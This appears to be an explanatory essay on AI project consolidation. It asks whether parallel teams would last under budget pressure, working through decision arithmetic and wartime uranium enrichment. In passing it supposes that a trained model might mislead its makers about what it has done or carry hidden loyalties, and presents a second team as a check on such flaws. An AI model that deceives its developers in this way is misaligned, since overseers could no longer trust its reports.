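# Whether parallel teams survive in a consolidated AI project: budget pressure, races and leadership consensus

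## Parallel teams, and the proposals to merge AI development

A consolidated AI project is one organisation, under one final authority, that does work several rivals did or could do separately. Suppose such a project has two teams, each with its own researchers and its own share of the project's compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models). Both are training models to reach the same goal, and after a year one team's model is clearly better. The next round of training will cost much more than the last, and someone has to decide whether to pay for both teams to continue or to put all the resources into the leading team.

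As of December 2026, nobody has set up a consolidated AI project, so there is no direct evidence of how long a second team would last in one or what could keep it going. The indirect evidence comes from older projects with a similar structure, in uranium enrichment, nuclear weapons, space and defence, and from AI companies that have had more than one team on the same problem. Loosely defined terms can make this evidence look stronger than it is.

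### Teams, routes and the people who pay

Parallel teams pursue the same goal separately inside one project, and each could finish without the other. The second condition excludes most teams in large organisations. If one group prepares the data and another runs the training, they are not parallel, because neither could deliver a model alone.

The front-runner is the team or approach that decision-makers currently believe is most likely to succeed. The second team is the parallel team they do not currently favour. Both labels describe an opinion, which can be wrong and can change after a disappointing training run. A down-selection is a decision to continue with fewer teams or approaches. A project has internal pluralism as long as its parallel teams have their own staff, resources and technical judgement. Judgement is probably the easiest of these to lose without anyone noticing, since a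 team with a full budget can still copy the front-runner's choices because its managers know what the leadership likes.

Leadership consensus means agreement among those who control resources that one approach is right. Once it forms, the second team needs a sponsor, a person or body with power over funds who wants that team to continue. The sponsor could be a legislator with a laboratory in her district or a member state that funds part of the project. A team without a sponsor can still be protected by a funding floor, a minimum of money or compute that a law, contract or charter guarantees to it, though whoever wrote the guarantee can usually amend it.

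A route is a technical approach to the goal, and one team may follow several. The wartime American atomic bomb project kept parallel routes open by funding several methods of enriching uranium. Later, the United States kept parallel teams, with both Los Alamos and Livermore designing nuclear weapons. Evidence about parallel routes does not automatically apply to parallel teams, because the case for each weakens for different reasons. A project keeps several routes open because it does not yet know which will work. Once one works well enough, the leadership has a decent argument for dropping the others, and may be right to do so. Part of the case for a second team remains even then, because if its job includes checking the other team's work, it has more to check once that work succeeds.

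The fate of a lagging enrichment method is fairly good evidence of how leaders treat a technical option that has fallen behind, but much weaker evidence of whether they would close a whole laboratory. Likewise, a laboratory's survival for decades does not show that anyone would keep funding a losing method. An AI project can easily have parallel teams without having parallel methods. If two teams both train large neural networks on similar text in similar ways, a flaw in that shared approach would cause both to fail.

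### Why anyone would want a second team

The simplest reason to keep parallel teams is to have a backup if the leading team fails. Training runs fail, important people leave, and a technical approach that looked sound for a year can turn out to be limited. When that happens, a project with a second team close behind loses some months, while a project without one has to rebuild from whatever the leading team left. The second team helps only if the two teams fail for different reasons, so it offers less protection when both use the same approach.

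A second team can also check the first team's claims. A team that reports its model is safe is judging its own work, and the leadership may lack the expertise to verify the report. People who have built a comparable model know where such reports tend to go wrong. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar point about whole projects. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can.) If Western AI development shrinks to one project, fewer actors have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. According to the same paper, it probably also becomes easier to build a model with secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

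A second team inside the merged project could restore some of this scrutiny, though it would be a weaker check than a rival company because both teams answer to the same people. Forethought worries that safeguards inside a single project would be easier to reverse because they would rest on policy rather than competitive survival, and this seems to apply to a second team too. While a company has rivals whether it wants them or not, the second team would last only as long as the project's leadership, or someone with power over the leadership, wanted to keep it.

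The remaining reason to keep parallel teams is that their models may have different flaws. A model can acquire a flaw in training that its makers do not notice, such as a tendency to mislead them about what it has done. A model that another team trained with different data and methods may not have that flaw, so the project could use it to examine the first model, or use it instead. It is uncertain how often this would work. Teams that share data, tools and a hiring pool may well produce models with much the same faults, in which case the project would gain little from paying for a second team.

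### Four ways a second team ends

The obvious way for a parallel team to end is closure. The leadership disbands the team, and its members leave or find other jobs in the project. Closure is the easiest ending to find in an archive because the decision is signed and dated.

The leadership can also merge the second team into the leading one. The leading team gains the staff and perhaps their best ideas, and may improve as a result. Outsiders may see this as strengthening the project, and in one sense it does. But the project immediately loses the second team's independent judgement, and it also loses the separate model unless the combined team decides to maintain it.

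A parallel team can gradually lose most of its resources without anyone deciding to end it. Say two teams start with half the compute each, and every quarter the leadership moves a fifth of the second team's share to the front-runner. After a year the second team has about 20% of the compute and the front-runner about 80%, although no single cut exceeded a tenth of the project's total. Compute is easier to reallocate than a factory because the same chips can usually serve either team, so the leadership doesn't have to build or scrap anything.

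If the second team is reassigned to supporting work, its members stay on the project but test the front-runner's model, prepare its data, or build smaller versions for customers. Some of this work is valuable, and testing in particular may preserve part of the check the second team provided. But the project no longer has a second team that could reach the goal by itself.

Slow loss of resources or reassignment can leave a team with its name but without the resources or independence to finish on its own. A reasonable test is whether the second team could still reach the goal with its current people, compute and plans if the front-runner's work collapsed tomorrow. If it would first need a large transfer of compute or a new set of senior researchers, it has already stopped being a working backup. Anyone who counts surviving teams in the historical record by their names will overestimate how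 many survived, because a gradual loss of resources, unlike a closure, often has no recorded date.

### Proposals to merge

These questions matter in practice because people are considering merging AI developers. In October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first was an international oversight body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect the most advanced systems while the companies stayed separate. The second was a merger of the leading laboratories, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Altman called it the "Demis plan", after Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. The third, which Altman described as terrible, was an outcome in which one company pulls so far ahead that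 it can cut its rivals off from chips.

Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) attributes the report to two people with knowledge of the meeting. OpenAI has not issued the three paths as formal strategy. The many articles that repeat the story add little confirmation, since they draw on the same original. They agree that Altman leaned towards the oversight body and told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. The second point makes it seem unlikely that OpenAI is about to dissolve itself into a consortium. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to choose within a year which path to support.

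The effect of a merger on parallel teams depends on how the laboratories would combine, which the accounts leave unclear. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes the main laboratories either merging or channeling their research through a single international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries. A consortium might leave each laboratory with its own staff and model, while a full merger would put them all under one leadership. Even a full merger would start with several capable teams from the founding companies, so the decision would be whether to keep them, not whether to create a second team. The comparison with CERN does not settle this either, since CERN itself has separate teams for its two large general-purpose detectors.

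According to Infobae, the appeal of a merger is that laboratories would stop competing and so lose the incentive to release ever more powerful systems without enough safety controls. Forethought's 2024 analysis noted that some racing could continue between teams within a single project. If so, leaders who keep their teams competing bring back part of the problem the merger was supposed to remove, and leaders who take the merger's purpose seriously have a principled reason, as well as a financial one, to close the second team.

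Forethought's best guess in its 2024 analysis was that centralising AI development is probably net bad because it concentrates power, though it labelled the piece a rough research note and held this conclusion loosely. It expected a single Western project to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also temper that racing and companies sometimes compete on safety too. The effect on a race with China was unclear. Pooling compute would speed the project up, but bureaucracy and reduced innovation would slow it down, and China might respond by accelerating.

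Calls from outside the industry are blunter. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the American left to press for nationalising the AI companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government ownership, whole or partial, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It argues that such ownership would leave officials to choose which firms and technical solutions to support, and would weaken the competition that now sorts good ideas from bad ones.

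The US Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, coordinates federal agencies and their dealings with AI companies and other groups. Despite its name, it does not merge AI companies or projects. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no statutory authority or budget at its launch. In November, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* still described the force's purpose as coordinating federal efforts.

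Europe has moved a little closer to joint AI development. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that will choose research projects and divide compute among them, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The laboratory absorbs no existing company. Compute will be scarce, and its managers have so far announced broad research themes rather than two teams with the same goal.

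In its public position at the end of November, OpenAI also assumed that the companies would stay separate. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits to how capable their systems become, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. That is closer to the oversight path than to a merger. Senior people seem to take a merger seriously enough to discuss it, but apparently nobody is carrying one out yet.

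The most detailed design for a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a work-in-progress note whose author expected many of the specifics to be wrong. It is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global communications satellite system. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The project would contract development out to "one or more companies", and members would ban frontier training runs outside it.

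Those words allow parallel teams but do not require them. The note's examples of major decisions are the goals that developers train into the models, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment, but not dropping a contractor. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could end the second team with its own votes, even if every other member objected. A company that loses a customer today can look for other investors and carry on, but under the ban on outside training, a contractor dropped from this project could not lawfully train a frontier model in any member country.

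The cost of parallel teams would give the leadership a strong motive to cut them. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and under the note's proposal, the project would fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A second team able to finish on its own would need runs of comparable size.

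## When a second team is worth its cost

A second team works like insurance against the leading team's failure. It is worth its cost if the leading team is likely enough to fail and the second team would then be likely enough to succeed. The arithmetic below shows how likely is enough. The numbers are invented unless a source is named, and it may help to read them as billions of dollars.

### The backup rule

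Call the front-runner A and the second team B. A reaches the goal with probability p. If it does, the project has what it wanted, and for now assume that B then adds nothing. A fails with probability 1 − p, and in that case B succeeds with probability q. If success is worth V, B adds (1 − p)qV on average. If B costs c, the project should keep it when

(1 − p)qV > c

Suppose success is worth V = 100, B costs c = 10, and B has a q = 0.5 chance of succeeding if A fails. When A's chance of success is p = 0.5, there is a 25% chance that A fails and B succeeds, so B adds 25 for a cost of 10. If A then has a good year and p rises to 0.9, that chance falls to 5% and B adds only 5, half its cost, even though its staff are no worse than before and their model may have improved. B breaks even at p = 0.8, where it adds 10.

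So closing B at p = 0.9 is not necessarily short-sighted. If the leaders' estimates are right, the money will do more good elsewhere.

But the estimates may be wrong. Suppose the leadership believes A's chance of success is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. B is worth 15, but the leadership values it at 5 and closes the team, saving 10 and giving up 15, for a net loss of 5. The error of 0.2 matters because B's value depends on the chance that A fails, which the leadership has put at 0.1 instead of 0.3. The opposite mistake, believing 0.7 when the truth is 0.9, also loses 5, since the leadership then pays 10 for a team worth 5. Overestimating A may be the more likely mistake, because much of what leaders know about A probably comes from its own managers, who have good reason to sound confident.

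The other probability, q, is also easy to get wrong. It is B's chance of success when A has failed, which can be much lower than B's overall chance. Suppose each team succeeds half the time. If their results are unrelated, q is 0.5. But if both rely on the same method, B might succeed 80% of the time when A does and only 20% of the time when A fails. B still succeeds half the time overall, so its record looks just as good, but q is now 0.2. At p = 0.5, B then adds 10, which only just covers its cost. At p = 0.7, with the same q, it adds 6, and the project should close it.

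A merger probably lowers q. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, warns that parallel trials may be correlated when one organisation runs them all and favours certain broad technical approaches. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, by Blanken and Lepore, distinguishes "true redundancy", "expanded capacity" and "portfolio diversification", which people tend to lump together in arguments about waste in military planning. Two AI teams with the same data and methods would add capacity but not much diversification, and capacity alone counts for little under the backup rule.

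### Running two teams to find out which is better

The backup rule treats p and q as fixed from the start. In practice, a project's leaders learn about its teams by watching them work, and they can learn more by watching two. The rule also covers only one benefit of parallel work, the hedge against an unsatisfactory outcome. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) lists that benefit and two others: better information for the eventual choice and options that stay open.

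Richard Nelson, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, had already built a model around the value of information. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he tried to quantify a conclusion from RAND's studies of Air Force research, that running several projects in the early, cheap stages could be the most efficient way to develop a weapon. His 1961 article includes a worked example about a fictional fighter aircraft, which Scherer sets out in full.

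Each prototype of the fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With a single prototype, the expected cost in millions is

10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the Air Force can finish a good one in the remaining 64% of cases. The expected cost is

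20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88

and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average in later development, so two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost to $90.8 million. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three is the best number.

This result depends on the prototype being cheap. If a prototype cost more than $12 million, a second one would no longer save enough money to cover its cost, although the time it saved could still justify it. Nelson recommended parallel work most clearly where the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

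He also did not recommend keeping every project to the end. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) quotes him on starting several efforts because first estimates are "notoriously unreliable", then shortening the list as the estimates improve. According to Lenfle, RAND's research also found that returns fell quickly beyond three or four parallel trials. The classic economic defence of parallel work therefore supports starting with several teams and planning to close most of them. It gives less support for keeping two teams permanently. According to RAND's description of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, however, it may sometimes be a good strategy to develop several systems completely, test them all, and choose only when it is time to award the production contract.

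When to drop a team depends on how fast the project learns. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, tested different rates of learning against the choices and outcomes of 21 real projects and found that a fairly slow rate fitted best. If that holds more widely, an early lead or a single disappointing result is weak evidence for cutting a team. But slow learning also makes parallel work more expensive, because the project has to fund both teams for longer before it knows which is better. Abernathy and Rosenbloom showed that real projects could collect the economic data needed for this choice, and suggested that ignoring it was costly.

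### Starting the second team later

So far B either runs alongside A or does not exist. A leadership could also wait, see whether A fails, and start B only then. Waiting saves money, because the project pays for B with probability 1 − p instead of always, which is an expected saving of pc. It also costs time. If a late success is worth D less than a prompt one, waiting loses D in the cases where A fails and B succeeds, for an expected loss of (1 − p)qD. Running both teams at once is therefore better when

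(1 − p)qD > pc

With p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and c = 10, the left side is 0.25D and the right side is 5, so D has to be above 20.

This comparison applies only while D, the loss from delay, is below 80. Once A has failed, starting B late gives the project q(V − D) on average for a cost of c, and if D is above 80, that gain is smaller than c. Nobody would then start B late, so the alternative to running it now is never running it. The backup rule applies again, and under it B adds 25 for a cost of 10.

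Scherer explains that D should contain the benefits a project would have produced in the years it was late. Suppose success is worth 100 because it brings in 10 a year until a fixed date ten years away. Ignoring interest, a two-year delay loses 20, so the project in the example above should run both teams at once if starting B late would delay success by more than two years.

As A progresses, waiting becomes more attractive well before B fails the backup test. At p = 0.7, B still passes because it adds 15 at a cost of 10, but D now has to exceed about 47 for running both teams to be better than waiting. Below that threshold, B is worth its cost as a backup, but leaders would still do better to close it and start again only if A fails.

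Scherer added the option of waiting to Nelson's fighter example. The Air Force builds one prototype, tests it, and builds another only if the first is poor, up to three in total. The expected cost drops to $80.4 million, below any of the parallel plans, while the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This plan saves $7.6 million compared with building two prototypes at once but takes about 15 months longer, so building two at once is better if saving a month is worth more than roughly half a million dollars.

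Scherer had studied this trade-off between money and time since the early 1960s, when he and Merton Peck worked on weapons development. In 1966 he found that it generally held under uncertainty, though some practitioners thought there was no trade-off. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told an informal meeting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. That is sometimes true, since Nelson's move from one prototype to two saves both time and money. In Scherer's analysis, learning from finished trials strengthened the case for running them one at a time. The case for parallel teams was stronger when they learned from each other while working, or when their outcomes differed enough that a second success was still worth having.

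One of Scherer's 1966 results is almost the opposite of Nelson's advice. Each trial had a 5% chance of success, and the goal was a 95% chance of at least one success over six periods. The cheapest plan was to schedule 6 trials in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one worked. This plan starts with few trials and adds more after each failure, while Nelson's Air Force starts with several and cuts. The plans differ because Nelson's prototypes cost little and give information about expensive later work, while each of Scherer's trials is a complete attempt. Small AI experiments look more like Nelson's prototypes, and full-scale training runs look more like Scherer's trials.

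All of this assumes that B could start late at the same cost and with the same chance of success. That seems optimistic for a team the project has disbanded and whose best people have left. Suppose closing B raises the cost of restarting it from 10 to 20 and lowers q from 0.5 to 0.4. With p back at 0.5, the late start is worth 10 on average even if the delay causes no loss, while keeping B throughout is worth 15. Leaders who plan to rebuild the second team when they need it should check what rebuilding would take.

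### When both teams need the same compute

The rules above treat c as extra money. But an AI project may have a fixed amount of compute and be unable to buy more at any price, so whatever B uses comes out of A's share.

Suppose that all the compute would give a single team a 0.8 chance of success. Split it equally between two teams whose results are independent, and let each have a chance s. The project fails only if both teams fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − s)². To match the single team, this has to be at least 0.8:

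(1 − s)² ≤ 0.2, so s ≥ 0.553

For two teams to do better than one, each must keep more than about 69% of the single team's chance of success with half of its compute. If halving the compute lowers a team's chance only to 0.6, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 0.84, so the split is worthwhile. If it lowers a team's chance to 0.5, the combined chance is 0.75, and the project would do better with one team.

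The requirement gets stricter as the single team gets better. If one team with all the compute has a 0.95 chance of success, each half-size team needs a 0.776 chance, or 82% of the single team's chance. The requirement also gets stricter when the teams share weaknesses. In the earlier case, where the single team has a 0.8 chance, suppose each half-size team has only a 0.2 chance of succeeding when the other fails. Each then needs a 0.75 chance overall, so halving the compute can lower a team's chance by no more than 0.05.

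The case for B is weakest if the goal requires one training run above a certain size. Two teams that each get half of the necessary compute will both fall short, however talented they are. The leadership could let the teams take turns with the full supply, but then B would start late. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns, however, a team with half the supply might have nearly the same chance of success as a team with all of it. Which of these holds for a future AI project is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one generation of models to the next.

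### Catching what the leading team missed

B can still be useful when A seems to succeed, because A's model may have a hidden flaw and B's researchers may be the people best placed to notice it. If B were only a backup, its value would shrink towards zero as A's success became certain. The political scientist Martin Landau made the general point about government agencies in 1969, writing that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect its errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints the passage.

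A check is worth more when A is more likely to succeed, because a flaw does little damage in a model that never works well enough to release. Let p now be the chance that A produces a model that passes the project's ordinary tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one such model in ten has a serious hidden flaw and that B's researchers would find it half the time. Finding it before release would prevent a loss of 200. This is twice the value of success, since a flawed model in wide use could do more harm than a good one does good. The check is then worth p × 0.1 × 0.5 × 200, or 10p. The table below adds this to B's value as a backup, using V = 100 and q = 0.5 as before.

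| A's chance of success | B as a backup | B as a check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

B costs 10. With the check included, B is worth keeping whenever p is below 1, and it breaks even when p = 1.

The result can easily change. If B trains its model on the same data and with the same methods as A, its researchers may share A's blind spots. If their chance of finding the flaw falls from 0.5 to 0.1, B's total value at p = 0.9 is 6.8, so B should close.

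The leadership could also have the model checked without funding a second team. Suppose a testing group that costs 2 could find the flaw with probability 0.4. At p = 0.9 the group is worth 7.2, for a net gain of 5.2, while the full second team is worth 14, for a net gain of only 4. A sensible leadership would then choose the testers. The need for checking therefore justifies keeping B only if people learn things by building a comparable model that they would not learn by testing someone else's. That seems plausible for some flaws, such as those that come from choices made early in training, but doubtful for flaws that any careful tester could find from outside.

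### Does duplication make anyone work harder?

Every formula so far assumes that A's probability of success is the same whether or not B exists. But people may respond to a rival team by working harder, or by relaxing because someone else will catch their mistakes. Political scientists have argued for decades about these effects in government agencies, where the usual instinct is to treat any overlap as waste.

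Landau attacked that instinct in his 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He described a flight on which the rudder failed and the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft, and argued that commercial airliners are reliable because they are full of redundancy. He also drew on John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can form a system more reliable than any of them, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes. Each added part multiplies the reduction in risk, so if one unit fails 10% of the time, two independent units both fail 1% of the time and three all fail 0.1% of the time. Acquisition Talk contrasts this with a process that has no spare parts. If it has a hundred steps that each work 99% of the time, the whole process works only 36.6% of the time.

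Landau's arithmetic holds for components that fail independently. A rudder works just as well when the aircraft has other ways to steer, but a government agency may slacken when another can do its job. Jonathan Bendor, who defended parallel agencies in a 1985 book, looked for evidence in city transport. *Redundancy in Public Transit* describes a bus agency and a rail district that served overlapping areas in the San Francisco Bay Area. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. The two together were more reliable than either alone, because they were almost completely independent and one agency's breakdown did not spread to the other.

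The same study found that a single integrated operator in Washington, D.C. ran more reliably than expected, largely because its technical design was conservative. A cautious single team may therefore be reliable without redundancy. But Washington's managers appeared to see finishing the rail system as their mission, and for several years they gave the old bus system too little support and attention. Washington seems closer to a consolidated AI project than the Bay Area does, since the same leaders oversaw both buses and trains and focused on the one they favoured. *Redundancy in Public Transit* found no clear evidence that merging the organisations itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran beside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

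Bendor also compared two regional agencies that drew up rival transit plans for Minneapolis-St. Paul. Their argument gave the state legislature a real choice and time to think about it, and nobody had proposed the final design at the start. The rivalry also became unpleasantly personal, and Bendor suggested formal rules for such contests. This is probably the most useful of the three cases for AI, because planning a transit system is closer to research than running buses and trains is. But it is a single case, and the agencies produced plans, which are much cheaper than railways.

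The strongest theoretical challenge comes from assuming that agencies have their own aims. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give a task, after which the agencies choose their policies or how hard to work. Duplicate agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others.

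*Redundancy and Reliability* shows why in a separate formal model of a team that has to prevent a system crash. A member's effort matters only if everyone else fails. That becomes less likely as the team grows, so each member takes less care and is more likely to fail. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) treats reliability as a public good for much the same reason, since everyone benefits from it and each person is tempted to let others provide it. If a lone team would succeed with probability 0.8, but adding a second makes both ease off until each has less than a 0.553 chance of success (the figure from the compute example), the project has paid for an extra team and become less likely to succeed.

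AI researchers probably wouldn't behave like this. A team that fears closure has a reason to work harder, and so does one that wants credit for getting there first. Shirking is more likely in checking for flaws, where each team may assume that the other has looked or will look. Bendor's evidence doesn't settle the matter, since the Bay Area agencies were disrupted by strikes and mechanical failures, and neither was relying on the other to do its job. On checking, Ting is closer to Landau than their disagreement suggests. Ting's model favours duplication when aims differ, and an AI project's leadership may well share A's goal of building a capable model but not A's interest in reporting that the model is safe.

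Ting also found that a leader may not need duplicate agencies if she can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. A merged AI project would have trouble threatening its only team this way, because closing A would mean abandoning the goal or waiting years for a replacement. Having B makes the threat believable, a benefit that none of the formulas above includes.

### Where the arithmetic fits AI badly

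Success in an AI project is probably a matter of degree. A may deliver a model that is useful but slower or less accurate than planned, and B's model may be better at some tasks even when A's is better overall. The project could also combine the two teams' work, much as the wartime bomb project combined enrichment methods. Lenfle argues from that project that managers can merge approaches or add new ones along the way, and don't always have to choose between them. These possibilities make B worth more than the backup rule implies. They also give the leadership a reason to merge the teams, since combining their work is easier when everyone reports to the same manager.

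The assumption that the teams fail independently is also weak. Sharing discoveries would help both teams improve faster, but it would also spread mistakes, so B would be more likely to fail for the same reasons as A. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 removed 60% of B's value as a backup, so how much the teams share matters, but the arithmetic doesn't show how much is best.

Nelson's case for parallel work depends on a cheap early stage that reveals which design is better. AI teams have something like it, because they can train small models before large ones. If results from small models predict results from large ones well, the efficient project has many small teams and only one full-scale training run. If they predict badly, the leadership learns little from the cheap stage and has to choose between paying for two full-scale runs and guessing which design is better.

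The leadership may also count only part of what B is worth. Scherer notes that when society gains more from an invention than its developer can capture, the best number of parallel paths for society is larger than the most profitable number. For AI, the gap could be widest in the checking role, because a hidden flaw may harm people who have no say in the project's budget. If the leadership would bear only half of the harm from a flawed model, then at p = 0.9 in the table it would value the check at 4.5 instead of 9. It would put B's total worth at 9.5 and close a team that costs 10 and is worth 14 to everyone together.

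Finally, c will rise above 10 if training costs keep climbing, as Forethought expects. With V = 100 and q = 0.5, raising c from 10 to 30 lowers the break-even point from p = 0.8 to p = 0.4, and at c = 50 a pure backup is not worth buying even if A is certain to fail. Success may also become more valuable, and if V grows as fast as c, the break-even point does not move. But V is a forecast, while the project has to pay c this year, so a leadership can agree that the second team is worth more than it costs and still be unable to find the money.

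## Budget pressure: uranium enrichment and the second fighter engine

When leaders say they are closing a second team to save money, they may be short of money or they may have lost faith in the team. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, because leaders who have lost faith in a team will usually mention its cost. American uranium enrichment helps distinguish the two explanations, since the same project had almost unlimited money during the Second World War and much less afterwards. It is mainly evidence about parallel technical routes rather than teams, although each route had its own laboratory at first. The second engine for the F-35 fighter is closer to a case of parallel teams, because two groups of companies each developed an engine for the same aircraft.

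### Four ways to enrich uranium

Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, which the wartime uranium bomb needed in concentrated form. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in weight. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Isotope Separation Methods* (2014) describes four ways of doing this:

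- A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, which throws the heavier atoms outwards and leaves gas slightly richer in uranium-235 near the centre. One machine separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes the gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. The plant has to repeat this hundreds of times.
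- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more. Separate containers then catch the two streams.
- Liquid thermal diffusion puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter atoms gather near the hot wall. They drift upwards, and workers draw off the slightly enriched liquid at the top.

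### Plenty of money and no favourite

In early 1942 S-1, a section of the government's wartime research office under Vannevar Bush, ran the American bomb effort. In March Bush told President Roosevelt that electromagnetic separation, which Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, might be a short cut to the bomb. Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". In May Bush asked James Conant, his deputy, to meet the section's leaders and recommend what to do about every approach, regardless of cost.

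According to Atomic Archive's *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*, the committee could not identify a clear front-runner, so on 23 May it decided not to abandon any method. It recommended pilot plants and full production planning for the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the "pile", a reactor that would make plutonium as an alternative to enriched uranium. Money was readily available, and the outcome of the war might have depended on the result. Thermal diffusion was not on the list. According to the Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research*, Philip Abelson was developing it for the Navy and had lost all contact with S-1.

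By the autumn Lawrence was ahead. Atomic Archive's *Isotope Separation Methods* recounts that the committee considered funding only his method until Conant dissuaded it. Nothing suggests that money was short, so his lead alone seems to have tempted the committee to drop the other methods. This might well have worked during the war, since Lawrence's machines did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. But the United States would have given up gaseous diffusion, which turned out to be much cheaper. The backup rule doesn't count this benefit, because it gives a second route no value once the first one succeeds.

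Work on the centrifuge ended in two steps, so sources disagree about the date. Plans to use it for production ended in November 1942. Westinghouse could not stop severe vibrations from breaking parts of its model machine, and Conant had already concluded in October that the project would probably drop the method. Research continued until January 1944, when the Army withdrew its support, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003) gives the same month for the end of all wartime centrifuge work.

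For those fourteen months, the centrifuge survived only in name, since scientists could still test it but nobody planned to build a plant with it. The reason seems to have been engineering problems rather than money, though the machines were not hopeless. Waters reports that a short wartime model ran for 93 days, while a longer one failed for reasons nobody determined. He was chief scientist of USEC, which was developing centrifuges when he wrote, so he had an interest in making the early work look good.

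Meanwhile the remaining methods were running into problems. In the summer of 1943, trouble making the barrier led the project to scale back K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so that it would only supply partly enriched uranium to Y-12, the electromagnetic plant. In the spring of 1944, with both plants suffering setbacks, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, urged General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, to build a thermal diffusion plant. Groves approved it in late June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant* describes the plant's 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high, which the contractor had 90 days to build. That schedule was conceivable because the Navy had researched the method for three years and was already building a pilot plant in Philadelphia.

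The project therefore got its new enrichment method from an outside organisation. The government's Uranium Committee had considered thermal diffusion in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing. If that committee had controlled all uranium research, there might have been no design for Groves to copy in 1944. If the members of a consolidated AI project banned frontier training elsewhere, as Forethought's design proposes, the project could not count on outsiders to keep developing a method it had rejected.

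By 1945 the project was running the three plants in series. S-50, the thermal plant, raised the share of uranium-235 to about 0.9%. K-25 raised it further, to as much as 23% as more of the plant came into use, and Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, raised it to 90%, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* concludes that all three plants were needed to make enough material for the war's only uranium bomb. The Y-12 National Security Complex's own history, *More radical changes at Y-12*, gives the other two plants less credit. It estimates that S-50 saved about a week and K-25 another two, so Y-12 alone would have needed about three more weeks.

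The three plants were no longer independent ways of making enriched uranium for a bomb. S-50 could not make bomb material by itself, and neither could K-25 at that stage, so a long breakdown at Y-12 would have stopped the uranium bomb. The project was using more enrichment methods than in 1943, but no more of them could do the whole job alone. Its backup was plutonium, which came from separate reactors.

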